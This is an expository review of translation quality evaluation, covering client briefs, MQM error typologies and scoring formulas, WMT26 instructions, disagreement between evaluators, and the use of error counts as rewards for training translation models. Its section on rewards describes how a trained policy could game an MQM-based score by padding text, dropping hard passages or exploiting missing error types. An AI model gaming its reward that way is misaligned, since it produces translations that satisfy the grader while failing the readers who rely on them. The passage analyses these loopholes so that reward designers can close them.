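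A model judge scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved the meaning and, separately, on how well it suited the instruction. For all but the smallest model, instructions raised the suitability score by about 10 points and the meaning score by about 3. Some gain in suitability was to be expected, because the judge marked both versions against an instruction that only one had been written to follow. It is more telling that two standard metrics, XCOMET-XL and ChrF++, fell in all five languages, perhaps partly because the reference translations were rather formal. *IFMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for following translation instructions, addresses the same weakness and points out that learned metrics can give a high score to a fluent translation that ignores the client's glossary or breaks the required file format.

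Human evaluators can use a brief when they have one. Kayano and Sugawara gave their evaluators the specifications for translating 33 Japanese companies' corporate philosophy statements, which were meant to appeal to global investors. The researchers followed Japanese industry guidelines and counted a style error as 1.5 points and an accuracy error as only 0.7, weights that would be dangerous for a medicine leaflet. Both expert evaluators assessed four machine-made versions and found the fewest weighted errors in Google Translate's output after ChatGPT had edited it to the specifications, and the most in the unedited output. COMETKiwi, a metric that uses only the source and the translation, scored the unedited output highest, by a small margin.

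The study is weaker evidence that the specifications themselves improved the translations. Adding them to ChatGPT's prompt lowered one expert's error score from 1.04 to 0.70 but barely changed the other's. Eighteen English-speaking readers, who did not see the Japanese, slightly preferred the version with specifications.

In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model with a reward based on a judge's scores for meaning and grammar, but not for following instructions. The trained model translated well but still made mistakes in following instructions on style, terminology and format, which Wang and colleagues considered predictable given the reward. They then trained it further to imitate the word choices of a larger model that followed instructions better. The final system averaged 4.49 out of 5 for following instructions, but results varied by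 language. All its translations from English into Japanese passed, compared with only 61% of those into Russian. These marks may be too generous, because the model that gave them had also been the judge in training.

### When the brief is silent

Clients often leave out most of the brief. Nord's example is "Could you please translate this text by Wednesday!" The translator can then draw on similar jobs, look for clues or ask the client. Clues are often good enough. For example, tiny print on a slip of paper from a box of pills is almost certainly a patient leaflet. But a grader who sees only the Spanish sentence and versions A and B doesn't have the slip of paper. Melby and colleagues say that different people may infer different specifications from the same job, which is why some of the group want all specifications written down.

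The compromise on minimum standards is one solution. A grader with no brief could reject D, which no ordinary client would want, and score A and B equally. These scores reflect what the grader knows, but they don't reward the policy more for producing the version that patients need. Translators who play it safe have a similar problem. Nord has suggested that clients who won't supply information must "take what they get", often a text that fits many uses. Matilde Nisbeth Brøgger, who studied medical translators, warned that this could lead to poor patient leaflets.

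The grader could instead guess the brief. Merx and colleagues tested something close to this by having a model read the surrounding paragraph, write its own instruction and then translate. With one model, this achieved 71% of the gain in suitability that human-edited instructions produced, and with another it achieved 80%. Just giving the model the paragraph helped little, and with one of the prompts it made the first model's translations worse. They also found that most of the benefit of an instruction came from describing the situation ("this is a conversation between friends"), and less from commands such as "use an informal tone".

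Guessing the brief is riskier in training. If a policy writes the brief that its own output will be judged against, training can reward it for writing easy briefs. A judge who guesses the brief after reading the outputs can also wrongly approve both A and B, by assuming that A is for a lawyer and B is for a patient. It would be safer to settle on one guessed brief before anyone sees an output and apply it to every candidate. Sometimes the best response is to ask the client, as Nord advises, but a reward that scores only finished translations gives no credit for asking a good question.

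### Instructions at WMT26

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known annual evaluation of machine translation. For its 2026 edition, it added instructions to every item in its general translation test (WMT, 2026). The instructions covered formal or informal address, glossaries, structured formats such as web pages and data files, and the reproduction of expressive spelling such as "yuhuuuuuu". Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that systems could ignore the instructions, but that failing to follow them would count as a translation error.

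When a participant asked whether an instruction might require turning a film review into a ranked list of recommendations, Kocmi replied that the task would test only translation. Kocmi also said that the human annotators would see the same instructions as the systems. Their scores therefore depend on the instruction as well as the source and the output. In the companion task, automatic graders look for errors in the submitted translations. WMT (2026) encouraged entrants in that task to use the instructions but did not require it.

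The instructions cover much less than a full brief. WMT's four categories correspond roughly to register, terminology, format and style in the list of 21, and do not include audience or purpose. They mainly test whether a system follows explicit instructions. By contrast, a translator told only that the leaflet is for patients has to work out that "except by medical prescription" should become "unless your doctor tells you to".

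## How MQM turns errors into a score

Even with a complete brief, an evaluator has to decide how much each departure from it matters. A missing exception in a dose warning is worse than a missing comma. Evaluators in the translation industry usually list the errors, weight each one by the harm it does, and subtract the total from a perfect score.

Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, describe two early error lists that many companies adopted. The LISA QA Model, from an association of localization companies, had 25 error types, and SAE J2450, for car service manuals, had seven. Both ranked errors by severity, so "recieve" for "receive" counted for less than a missing "not" in a critical instruction. But companies kept adapting the lists to their own needs, and the same translation might score 99% under one version and 93% under another.

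The EU-funded project QTLaunchPad developed MQM to permit such adaptations while keeping a shared vocabulary. MQM is a framework for building metrics, each of which uses a selection of error types from a catalogue that held 114 by October 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) presents the current version, which combines a typology for classifying errors with a scoring model for turning them into a number.

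### Seven dimensions and four severities

The typology has seven top-level dimensions. The international standard ISO 5060 has matching main categories, according to *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, an article on the translation-industry news site Slator. The examples below are invented errors in an English version of the medicine leaflet.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
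|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Terms that the subject or client requires | "Acetaminophen" where the client's glossary has "paracetamol" |
| Accuracy | Whether the meaning matches the source | Version D, "Do not take the stated dose unless a doctor prescribes it" |
| Linguistic conventions | Grammar, spelling and punctuation | "Do not takes more than the stated dose" |
| Style | Register and house style | A 60-word sentence where the style guide sets a limit of 20 |
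| Locale conventions | Local formats for numbers, dates and addresses | "1.000 mg" for a thousand milligrams, which a British reader would take for one |
| Audience appropriateness | Whether the content suits these readers | A Spanish emergency number for patients in Britain |
| Design and markup | Layout and formatting | A warning that has lost its bold type |

The dimension doesn't determine how serious an error is. "1.000 mg" is a mistake in punctuating a number, but it could lead someone to take the wrong dose. Evaluators therefore record a severity for each error as well as a type:

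| Severity | Usual multiplier | Effect on the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | None that the translator should pay for | A reviser would have preferred "label" to "stated dose" |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable or clear the text is | "Do not takes" |
| Major | 5 | Seriously affects understanding or use | The line omits the doctor's exception |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | Version D |

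Evaluators often want to comment on wording that isn't wrong, and the neutral level lets them do so without lowering the score. For example, someone who would have written version C of the leaflet line ("Never take more than the label says unless a doctor has told you otherwise") can suggest it to the translator who wrote version B ("Do not take more than the stated dose unless your doctor tells you to"). If every suggestion counted as an error, the score would partly measure how closely a translation resembled the one the evaluator would have written, much as BLEU measures resemblance to a reference. Lommel and colleagues also use the neutral level for errors that are not the translator's fault, which might include a wrong term in the client's glossary.

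Evaluators use the brief to tell errors from wordings they merely dislike. Version A, "Do not exceed the indicated dose except by medical prescription", might lose a point or two in the patient leaflet but none as a court exhibit. QTLaunchPad's *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013) gives the example of a text explaining that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator into Hungarian can leave this out, and the evaluator should not count it as an omission, because educated Hungarian readers already know it.

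### Choosing what to count

*Preliminary Stage*, part of an online tutorial on MQM, makes the project manager responsible for building the metric. The manager starts from the brief, or reconstructs a plausible one if nobody wrote it down, then chooses the error types, the weight of each type, the severity multipliers and the pass mark. No single metric suits every job, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor or neutral in another.

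For example, QTLaunchPad describes a company that uses machine translation to give its software customers support articles on demand. The company wants to know whether customers can use the articles, so its metric has only five error types: unintelligible text, mistranslation, text left in the source language, wrong terminology and misspelling. Clumsy style does not lower the score. A manager can also keep an error type but change its weight, which is normally 1. Lommel and colleagues suggest giving accuracy more weight than style in legal content, and raising the weight of style or audience appropriateness in marketing.

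A draft from W3C's Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group advises managers to check as few error types as the client's requirements allow. This makes the evaluator's job easier, since narrow categories are harder to tell apart than broad ones.

### Calculating the score

Suppose an evaluator checks an 800-word translation and finds six minor errors and one major error. The penalty total is

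P = Σ (number of errors × severity multiplier × weight of the error type),

where the sum runs over every combination of type and severity. If all the types have a weight of 1, P = 6 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 11. To compare texts of different lengths, the evaluator converts this to a penalty per 1,000 words, where L is the number of words checked:

N = 1,000 × P / L = 1,000 × 11 / 800 = 13.75

The simplest score, which MQM's developers call the raw score, is 100 − 100 × P / L, or about 98.6 here. It is only loosely the share of the text that is free of errors, as Lommel and colleagues describe it, because a major error counts as five faulty words however many words it affects. Raw scores are hard to interpret because nearly all of them are close to 100. A legal client who tolerates 5 penalty points per 1,000 words needs a score of at least 99.5, while a client who runs a peer-support forum for technical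 problems might tolerate 28 points and accept 97.2.

Calibration stretches this narrow range so that every client can use the same pass mark. If T is the pass mark and A is the number of points the client will accept per 1,000 words, the calibrated score is

S = 100 − N × (100 − T) / A.

With a pass mark of 90, the two clients reach opposite verdicts on the same translation:

| | Legal client | Help-forum client |
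|---|---|---|
| Points accepted per 1,000 words (A) | 5 | 28 |
| Deduction for each point per 1,000 words | 10 / 5 = 2 | 10 / 28 ≈ 0.36 |
| Calibrated score | 100 − 27.5 = 72.5 | 100 − 4.9 ≈ 95.1 |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

Calibration doesn't change which translations pass. When N equals A, the score equals T, so a translation passes whenever its penalty per 1,000 words is no higher than the client accepts. The raw score of 98.6 would also have failed with the legal client and passed with the forum.

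The important choice is therefore A. A manager can set it by asking the client how many minor or major errors would be acceptable in 1,000 words. Lommel and colleagues also describe an organization that derived it from old evaluations. Its evaluators had marked errors but judged acceptability by overall impression, rejecting some translations with two or three errors and accepting others with twenty. The organization calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, chose the weights that best reproduced this threshold, and tried them on new work. It still asks evaluators whether the result matches their impression. This is a sensible check, but because the formula was fitted to earlier judgements of quality, it summarizes those judgements and doesn't measure quality independently.

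### Critical errors and long texts

A penalty of 25 points is not always enough to fail a translation with a critical error. A 1,000-word leaflet that contained version D and no other mistakes would score 91.1 under the help-forum client's tolerance and pass. Even under the legal client's tolerance, the same error in a 5,000-word document would add only 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, giving a score of exactly 90.

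For this reason, many systems fail any translation that has a critical error, whatever its score. The multiplier of 25 then affects only the recorded score. Under this rule, classifying an error as critical rather than major can decide whether a translation passes, so the client and translator should agree beforehand on how to tell the two apart.

Length also complicates the scoring of ordinary errors. The formula above is linear, so it allows ten times as many errors in a text ten times as long. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, quote a large institutional client whose evaluators disagreed with the results. The evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but they would not accept seven in a seven-page sample and preferred to fail it at three or four.

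Gladkoff and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve that rises more and more slowly. The number of penalty points allowed in a text of x words is

E(x) = a ln(1 + bx),

where the client's answers for two different lengths fix a and b. A client who accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250 words gets a ≈ 3.688 and b ≈ 0.00288. The two rules then allow:

| Words | Linear rule | Logarithmic rule |
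|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 12.5 |

The score becomes T + (100 − T) × (1 − P / E(x)). If the legal client gave these answers, the 800-word translation would score 75.0 instead of 72.5, because the curve is slightly more lenient below 1,000 words. Oddly, under this formula, two 1,000-word chapters with four minor errors each would pass separately but fail as a single 2,000-word file.

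The evidence for the curve comes from quality managers at three large companies, who said how many minor errors they would accept in samples of up to 20 pages. One accepted five errors in five pages, seven in ten and eight in twenty. A logarithmic curve fits this manager's answers much better than a straight line. But the questions included repeated instructions not to calculate, which hints that the proportional answer is wrong, and Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge that the small survey may be biased. They also cite a 5,000-word marketing translation with 23 minor errors, which passed under the linear rule although human reviewers rejected it. The curve would have allowed only 16. People probably become less tolerant per page as texts get longer, since the institutional client had noticed this in ordinary work, but the curve's exact shape is much less certain.

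### The weights used by WMT and ISO 5060

WMT, which has used MQM in its human evaluations since 2021, ranks translation systems and has no client to accept or reject the work. Its weights come from a 2021 study by Freitag, Foster and colleagues. *Experts, Errors, and Context* reports how professional translators marked errors in news translations by people and machines. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A segment (usually a sentence) too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors gets a penalty of 25. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on context. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart, so the number is not an estimate of how much harm a major error does. By contrast,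 ISO 5060, *Translation services*, defines severity by the translation's purpose. A minor error does not prevent the translation from fulfilling its purpose, a major error can, and a critical error does. Version D is critical by that definition, but under WMT's weights it would be penalized only as much as five minor grammar errors.

### An error count as a reward

ISO 5060 covers only evaluation by people, but a training reward needs scores for far more outputs than people could mark. The translation-management program translate5 has a mode that could supply them. An AI model marks the errors, and the program calculates the score from weights set by a project manager. The AI affects the score by choosing each error's severity, although the program's makers stress that it never decides the score. With the usual multipliers, if the AI labels a major error as minor, the penalty is 4 points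 smaller.

MQM's developers warn against scoring very short texts because evaluators can learn little about a document from a sample of under 250 words, and because they often disagree about individual sentences. Lommel and colleagues make an exception to the first concern when the sample is the whole text, which it usually would be in training, but disagreement between evaluators would still be a problem.

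A big advantage of using an error count as the reward, rather than a comparison with a reference, is that every output without errors scores 100. The policy doesn't have to match one particular translation among many good ones. Under the patient brief, versions B and C of the leaflet line both score 100, A loses a point or two, and D comes last. Under BLEU with B as the reference, D beat both A and C.

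Because of this tie, the reward also gives the policy no incentive to improve on a translation that has no errors, even if another version is far better written. And a translation gets the top score whenever the judge finds no errors, even if the judge missed some. If the pass or fail verdict were the reward, many more translations would tie. The help-forum client's policy could then leave six minor errors and a major one in every 800 words and still get the full reward.

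Below the maximum score, the reward depends on how errors are weighted against each other. Five minor errors lose as many points as one major error, so a policy that removes six minor errors but introduces a major one gains a point. Making up for a failure on one criterion with points from others is called compensation. Some compensation is reasonable, because many small errors can make readers distrust a text or give up on it. But correcting 25 commas should never make up for a wrong dose. A higher multiplier only increases the number of minor errors a policy has to remove to offset a serious one. Automatic failure prevents compensation for critical errors, though not for major ones, provided that an output with a critical error always gets a lower reward than one without.

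Calibration affects training when one policy translates for several clients. For a single source text and client, changing A never changes which of two translations scores higher. But the same error lowers the score 5.6 times as much in the legal client's text as in an equally long text for the help forum, so the policy gains more by avoiding it in the legal text. A designer would probably want this. Length has a similar effect that is harder to justify, because under the linear rule a minor error lowers the score ten times as much in a 100-word text as in a 1,000-word text.

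The choice between source length and translation length matters a great deal in training. MQM evaluators usually count the words of the source text, as does Prieto Ramos (2023) in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, a scheme for translations at international institutions. ISO instead relates the penalty to the number of characters, words or lines in the translation. Using the translation's length makes little difference when grading translators who aren't trying to exploit the formula, but it would reward a policy for padding. If the 800-word translation grew to 1,000 words with the same errors, its penalty would fall from 13.75 to 11 points per 1,000 words, and a client who accepts up to 12 would pass it.

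An evaluator might mark the padding itself as an error, but that would not always make it unprofitable. Adding w words at a cost of p penalty points lowers the penalty per word whenever

(11 + p) / (800 + w) < 11 / 800, that is, p < 11w / 800.

The policy would gain as long as it added at least 73 words for each new minor error. Writing "in the event that" for "if" and "at the present time" for "now" could add many words before an evaluator objected. A translation that already has more errors gains more from padding.

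Dividing by the length of the source prevents this because the policy cannot change the source. But the policy can still do the opposite and leave out difficult passages. If translating a hard paragraph would produce two major errors, the policy would lose 10 points. Dropping the paragraph would lose only 5 if the judge counts the omission as one major error. WMT evaluators also mark at most five errors per segment, so once a segment has five major errors, the policy can add more without losing points.

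Finally, a fault doesn't lower the score if it doesn't belong to any of the chosen error types. The five-type metric for support articles covers mistranslated text and text left in the source language, but not missing text. A policy trained on it could delete every sentence that was hard to translate without losing points. Even an empty page would get full marks, because it contains no misspellings, mistranslations or wrong terms, unless the judge stretched one of the five types to cover it. This gap hardly matters when people use the metric to grade ordinary work, because no company would accept an empty page from a translator.

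A typology can also have gaps because its designers had particular languages in mind. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when evaluators apply categories designed for European languages to Asian ones, and presents a typology adapted to make the marking more accurate.

According to W3C's glossary *MQM Terminology*, counting only some of a metric's error types inflates scores, and a multiplier can correct for this. The multiplier may bring scores back to a realistic level, but it doesn't penalize the policy for the uncounted errors.

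A better fix is to include broad categories as well as narrow ones. In a 2014 example from Lommel and colleagues, a metric lists mistranslation and omission separately but also includes "accuracy" for any other problem of that kind. MQM also has an "other" category for errors that fit nowhere else. Managers who follow the advice to check as few error types as possible may leave these catch-alls out, which is reasonable for grading but risky for training. Catch-alls also give the judge more discretion, because they don't specify which faults to look for.

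## When qualified evaluators disagree

Two qualified people can apply the same typology, weights and brief to a translation and still give it different scores. One may have missed an error, they may have understood the source or the brief differently, or they may simply have different tastes. Suppose a patient leaflet contains version A of the dose warning with a typing error: "Do not exceed the indicated does except by medical prescription". One evaluator marks three minor errors and the other marks none:

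| Words | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "does" | Minor | No error | Evaluator 2 read past the typing error |
| "medical prescription" | Minor | No error | Evaluator 1 thinks "prescripción" covers any instruction from a doctor, and evaluator 2 thinks it means a written prescription |
| "indicated" | Minor | No error | Evaluator 1 prefers "stated" |

Without the last column, which a dataset of error marks would normally leave out, the three rows look the same, but they need different responses. Evaluator 2 would accept the typing error as soon as someone pointed it out, and the manufacturer could say what it meant by "prescripción". Nobody can settle whether "stated" is better than "indicated", so evaluator 1 should have marked that preference as neutral. The right penalty is 1 or 2 points, depending on the manufacturer's answer. The evaluators gave 3 and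 0 points, so averaging their scores gives 1.5, which is wrong in either case.

Errors in the source text also cause disagreements. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-translated test questions. One English question had "terrestrial plants" where it should have had "planets", and the German translation repeated the mistake. An evaluator who compares the two texts finds no error, but one who checks whether the German question makes sense finds one. About 8% of the errors marked by professional translators were in passages where a model had flagged something odd in the English.

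### Early measurements of agreement

In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues from which WMT took its weights, three professional translators marked each segment. For English–German, the harshest of the six raters gave 45% more penalty points per segment than the most lenient. For Chinese–English, the difference was 79%. One English–German rater often marked awkward style, while another hardly ever did.

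Measured agreement varies with the method. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) quotes pairwise agreement from Freitag and colleagues of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) applies Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, to that group's English–German marks. Kappa for whole segments was only 0.208 for the 2020 data and 0.230 for 2021. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.456 and 0.501 for the highlighted words.

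Evaluators agree more easily that a sentence contains an error than on what type of error it is. In an English–Croatian study, *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 on which types it contained. Two annotators also identified the same word-order error but highlighted different words.

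### What evaluators change when they look again

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators review error marks on news translations into German and English. The marks came from the same person, another translator or a model, and the reviewers did not know which. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. The ranges below cover the two language pairs:

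| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added per 100 existing marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41 |
| Another translator | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59 |
| A model | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202 |

Most of the marks that reviewers added to their own work were probably for errors they had missed, although some reviewers may have been fussier the second time. Reviewers also deleted about twice as large a share of other translators' marks as of their own. The difference, 11 to 14 marks in every 100, roughly shows how often people disagree because they interpret the text differently or have different tastes.

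Reviewers can also agree with a mark because it is already there. To test for this, Riley and colleagues planted false "major" errors on random words that none of the three original raters had marked. Reviewers left 12.8% of these unchanged in the Chinese–English texts and 24.8% in the English–German ones. A few reviewers accounted for much of the false errors kept, including one who kept 78.8%.

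Reviewing still seems to improve the marks. Riley and colleagues compared separate groups of raters on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal. When both groups' marks had been reviewed, agreement rose from about 0.57 to 0.65 for English–German and from about 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English. This increase can't be due to one group copying the other, because the groups were separate.

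### Comparing people with models

In *Beyond Prompts* (October 2026), Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues had three professional linguists mark the errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations, and counted two marks as a match if they shared at least one character. On average, a linguist found 46.8% of the errors that a colleague had marked, and 44.3% of the linguist's own marks matched one of the colleague's. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 45.5 out of 100.

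Experts agreed more about serious errors, finding 65.3% of those a colleague had marked. This fell to 54.0% when counting only the errors they also rated at least 3 on a five-point severity scale, so they often noticed the same problem but disagreed about how much it mattered. They agreed most about which of two translations was better, with their marks favouring the same one 75.3% of the time.

GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 48.7 against the experts, and a combination of three companies' models scored 52.1. The models' advantage depends on the generous matching rule. Under a stricter rule that gave only partial credit for partial overlap, the share of matching marks fell 14 to 20 points for the single models but only 6 for the experts. The combination was also worse than the experts at picking the better translation, which it did 69.3% of the time.

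Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, covered 70 language pairs. Agreement between human MQM scores nearly always fell below an alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions, although they doubt this standard is realistic for translation. On a separate set of WMT translations, F1 between human annotators was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The four models they tested, which were not the strongest available, scored 0.12 to 0.17 on minor errors.

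In 25 of the 70 language pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other, and in seven it agreed significantly worse. Twenty of the 25 were pairs without English, where human agreement was especially low. A model can therefore pass this test because the people are inconsistent. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that the model could replace human evaluators.

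High agreement would not prove that either side was right. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked 108 error marks that online workers had made in computer-written summaries of weather, phone and football data. The workers had passed a qualification test, but Kasner and colleagues judged only 45% of their marks correct. The model marks they judged correct overlapped with the workers' marks by only 24%. A model that agreed more closely with these workers might have marked errors less accurately.

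### Is disagreement inherent in language?

The MQM Council, the group of volunteers that develops the framework, accepts low agreement between evaluators. Lommel and colleagues, presenting the Council's work, call it "not a bug, but a feature". They argue that readers can't know for certain what an author meant, and that each reader's interpretation depends on their culture, education and profession. They conclude that evaluators are bound to disagree about single sentences, and that an automatic score for one sentence "makes no sense", whatever method produces it. Trained evaluators tend to agree on larger samples. Lommel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a stable score required more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words.

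Good evidence supports the advice about larger samples. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking translation systems reliably would take 951 rated segments per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The explanation is less convincing because it accounts for disagreements that come from different readings, and perhaps from taste, but not for those that arise when an evaluator misses a clear error, such as "does" for "dose".

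Larger samples also leave some errors untouched. Suppose an evaluator's score for a translation is

s = q + b + h + e,

where q is its true quality, b is a bias that all evaluators share about translations of that kind, h is this evaluator's harshness or leniency, and e is random error. If h typically varies by 2 points and e by 4, and the two are independent, then the typical error apart from b is:

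| Evaluators | Sentences marked by each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √(4 + 16) ≈ 4.5 |
| 1 | 100 | √(4 + 0.16) ≈ 2.0 |
| 4 | 100 | √(1 + 0.04) ≈ 1.0 |

Scoring more sentences reduces random error, and adding evaluators also reduces the effect of individual harshness, but neither reduces b, the bias the evaluators share. Statistical corrections for harshness don't reduce it either. Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015), in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, trained nine novice raters, whose average scores ranged from 4 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. Most were consistent with themselves, so a statistical model could estimate the score an average rater would have given each translation, but that estimate still includes the shared bias.

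Freitag and colleagues found what looks like a shared bias towards literal translation. One of their ten English–German translations was a human paraphrase that moved as far as possible from the usual wording. Professional translators using MQM ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations. A group of 276 crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, and it came last in WMT's original evaluation. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

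Models can share a bias that people don't have. Almaghout and colleagues examined translations that were meant to be in Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human evaluators consistently gave these zero, with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave them high scores because the meaning was accurate, despite explicit instructions to give zero for the wrong variety, and averaging the models' scores would have kept this mistake.

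### Two graders for one exam

The American Translators Association (ATA) judges certification candidates on only two translated passages of about 250 words each. Under ATA's *Grading Procedure*, two graders mark each anonymous exam. A passage fails at 18 error points, and candidates need a pass from both graders on both passages. If the two graders disagree, a third marks the exam. According to an older ATA handout, the two original graders first consult each other, which gives them a chance to catch errors that one of them missed.

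ATA deals with many disagreements before anyone takes the exam. According to The ATA Chronicle (2022), graders translate each passage themselves and can change it if they find an ambiguity. They then agree on lists of acceptable and unacceptable translations. For example, they might decide to deduct four points for writing "Treasury Ministry" in one paragraph and "Finance Ministry" in the next, and one point for a misplaced comma. Most translators can't rewrite an ambiguous source, but a client could still agree on such a list.

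The graders also only need to agree on whether a translation passes. In the study by Mariana and colleagues, two ATA-certified translators gave a student's work 66.9% and 58.3%, and may have marked different errors. Both scores were well below the equivalent of ATA's pass mark, so both graders would have failed it. If a training reward used the exact score, differences like this would change the reward even when the graders agreed on the result.

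### Combining judges in training

In training, a judge usually scores each output alone, which the MQM Council thinks is meaningless. The problem is less serious over the many thousands of scores used in training, because random errors largely cancel out, although they slow learning. But a consistent preference doesn't cancel out, so if evaluator 1 were the only judge, the policy would learn to avoid "indicated", although nothing is wrong with the word.

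Averaging several judges' scores reduces the influence of each judge's taste, but it favours outputs that nobody objects to. Suppose four judges score versions B and C of the leaflet line equally, except that one takes a point off C because "Never" sounds too stern. C then averages a quarter of a point less than B, even if the other three judges privately prefer it. Over many sentences, the policy may learn to write blandly.

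A designer could instead require several judges to mark an error before it counts. Suppose each of three judges has a 50% chance of noticing a real error, which is close to the rate among Popov and colleagues' experts, and a 20% chance of marking an acceptable wording as an error. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Rule | Real error | Acceptable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average the penalties | Half the penalty on average | A fifth of the penalty on average |
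| Penalize if two of three mark it | Penalized 50% of the time | Penalized 10% of the time |
| Penalize only if all three mark it | Penalized 12.5% of the time | Penalized 0.8% of the time |
| Penalize if anyone marks it | Penalized 87.5% of the time | Penalized 49% of the time |

Penalizing only the errors that every evaluator reports protects good translations from individual tastes, but it would be dangerous for dose warnings because most real errors would go unpenalized. It makes more sense to require unanimity for style and to act on a single report of a critical error, preferably after someone has checked it. Judges who tend to miss the same errors would do worse than the table suggests. Popov and colleagues got a slightly higher F1 by combining three different models (52.1) than three runs of the same model (50.8).

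Voting also requires a way to tell whether two marks refer to the same error. One judge may highlight "prescription" while another highlights the whole phrase "except by medical prescription" and assigns a different category and severity. Popov and colleagues avoided voting for this reason and had a model merge the three reports. A second judge could instead review the first one's marks, which should catch more missed errors than a vote. But the reviewer may defer to the earlier judge, so designers would need to plant false errors occasionally, as Riley and colleagues did.

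Finally, the designer can keep every judge's score as well as the combined one. Penalties of 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as 3, 0 and 0, but in the first case the judges may well have seen the same typing error, while in the second one judge has seen something that the others missed or don't mind. The training software could give a disputed score less influence or send the output to a person. It shouldn't deduct points for disagreement, because that would penalize version C again. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a score is right either, since the models were consistently wrong about Egyptian Arabic.

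A reviewer still can't tell from the scores why the judges differ. Thellmann and colleagues asked their translators to correct each faulty translation, let them add a comment, and used the comments to investigate irregular marks. From notes like these, a reviewer could see that evaluator 1 had corrected a typing error in "does" and expressed a preference about "indicated".

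## Merits that an error count does not record

Evaluators who agree about every error in a translation can still overlook what makes it good. In the Soviet comedy *Gentlemen of Fortune*, a kindly kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and recites a rhyming couplet: "Ya zloy i strashny sery volk, ya v porosyatakh znayu tolk!" Word for word, this is roughly "I am a wicked and scary grey wolf, I know all about piglets". Russian speakers now quote it to present themselves, jokingly, as formidable or very experienced. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, give two translations by the same model, Claude Opus 5.5:

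- a safe one: "I'm the big bad scary wolf, / I know a thing or two about piglets"
- an inventive one, which begins "I'm the big bad wolf, so grim and gruff" and ends "and piglets? Oh, I know my stuff!"

The safe version is accurate and grammatical, so an MQM evaluator might well give it 100. The inventive version keeps the rhyme and the mock menace, but the wolf in the Russian original doesn't call himself gruff, and a strict evaluator could deduct a point for that. At best, the inventive version ties with the safe one, because any two translations without marked errors get the same score.

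An error is a fault measured against a standard the evaluator already has, such as the meaning of the source, the rules of grammar or the brief. A merit is something a translation does well that no standard required. A fine translation of a novel may have many merits despite a few errors, unlike the safe couplet, which has no errors but few merits.

A merit that someone foresees can become a requirement. Opus wrote the rhymed version after receiving a short, human-checked note on why the line is hard to translate. Zamaraeva and colleagues wrote such notes for 71 famous quotations from five films and gave them to a model judge along with approved translations. The judge's error scores ranked different ways of prompting the translator much as a human evaluator did, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.73 for the two newest translation models. Three learned metrics scored the same passages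 without the notes or the approved translations, and their average correlations with the human ranking were all negative. The human evaluator had also approved the notes, which may have made the judge look better than it is.

This method covers only merits that someone thought of in advance. The approved translation of the couplet, "I'm the Big Bad Wolf, and I know a piglet or two!", doesn't rhyme, because nobody had found a good rhyme when it was written. The judge had instructions to find no errors in a translation identical to the approved one, so a rhyming version could match its score but not beat it.

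### Published translations and machine output

Literary translation depends heavily on merits that an error count does not record. For *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) collected 188 paragraphs from books such as *Jane Eyre*, *The Metamorphosis* and *Kairos*. They paired each paragraph with at least one published human translation and the output of nine machine systems, for a total of 2,188 translations in four language pairs involving English, German and Chinese.

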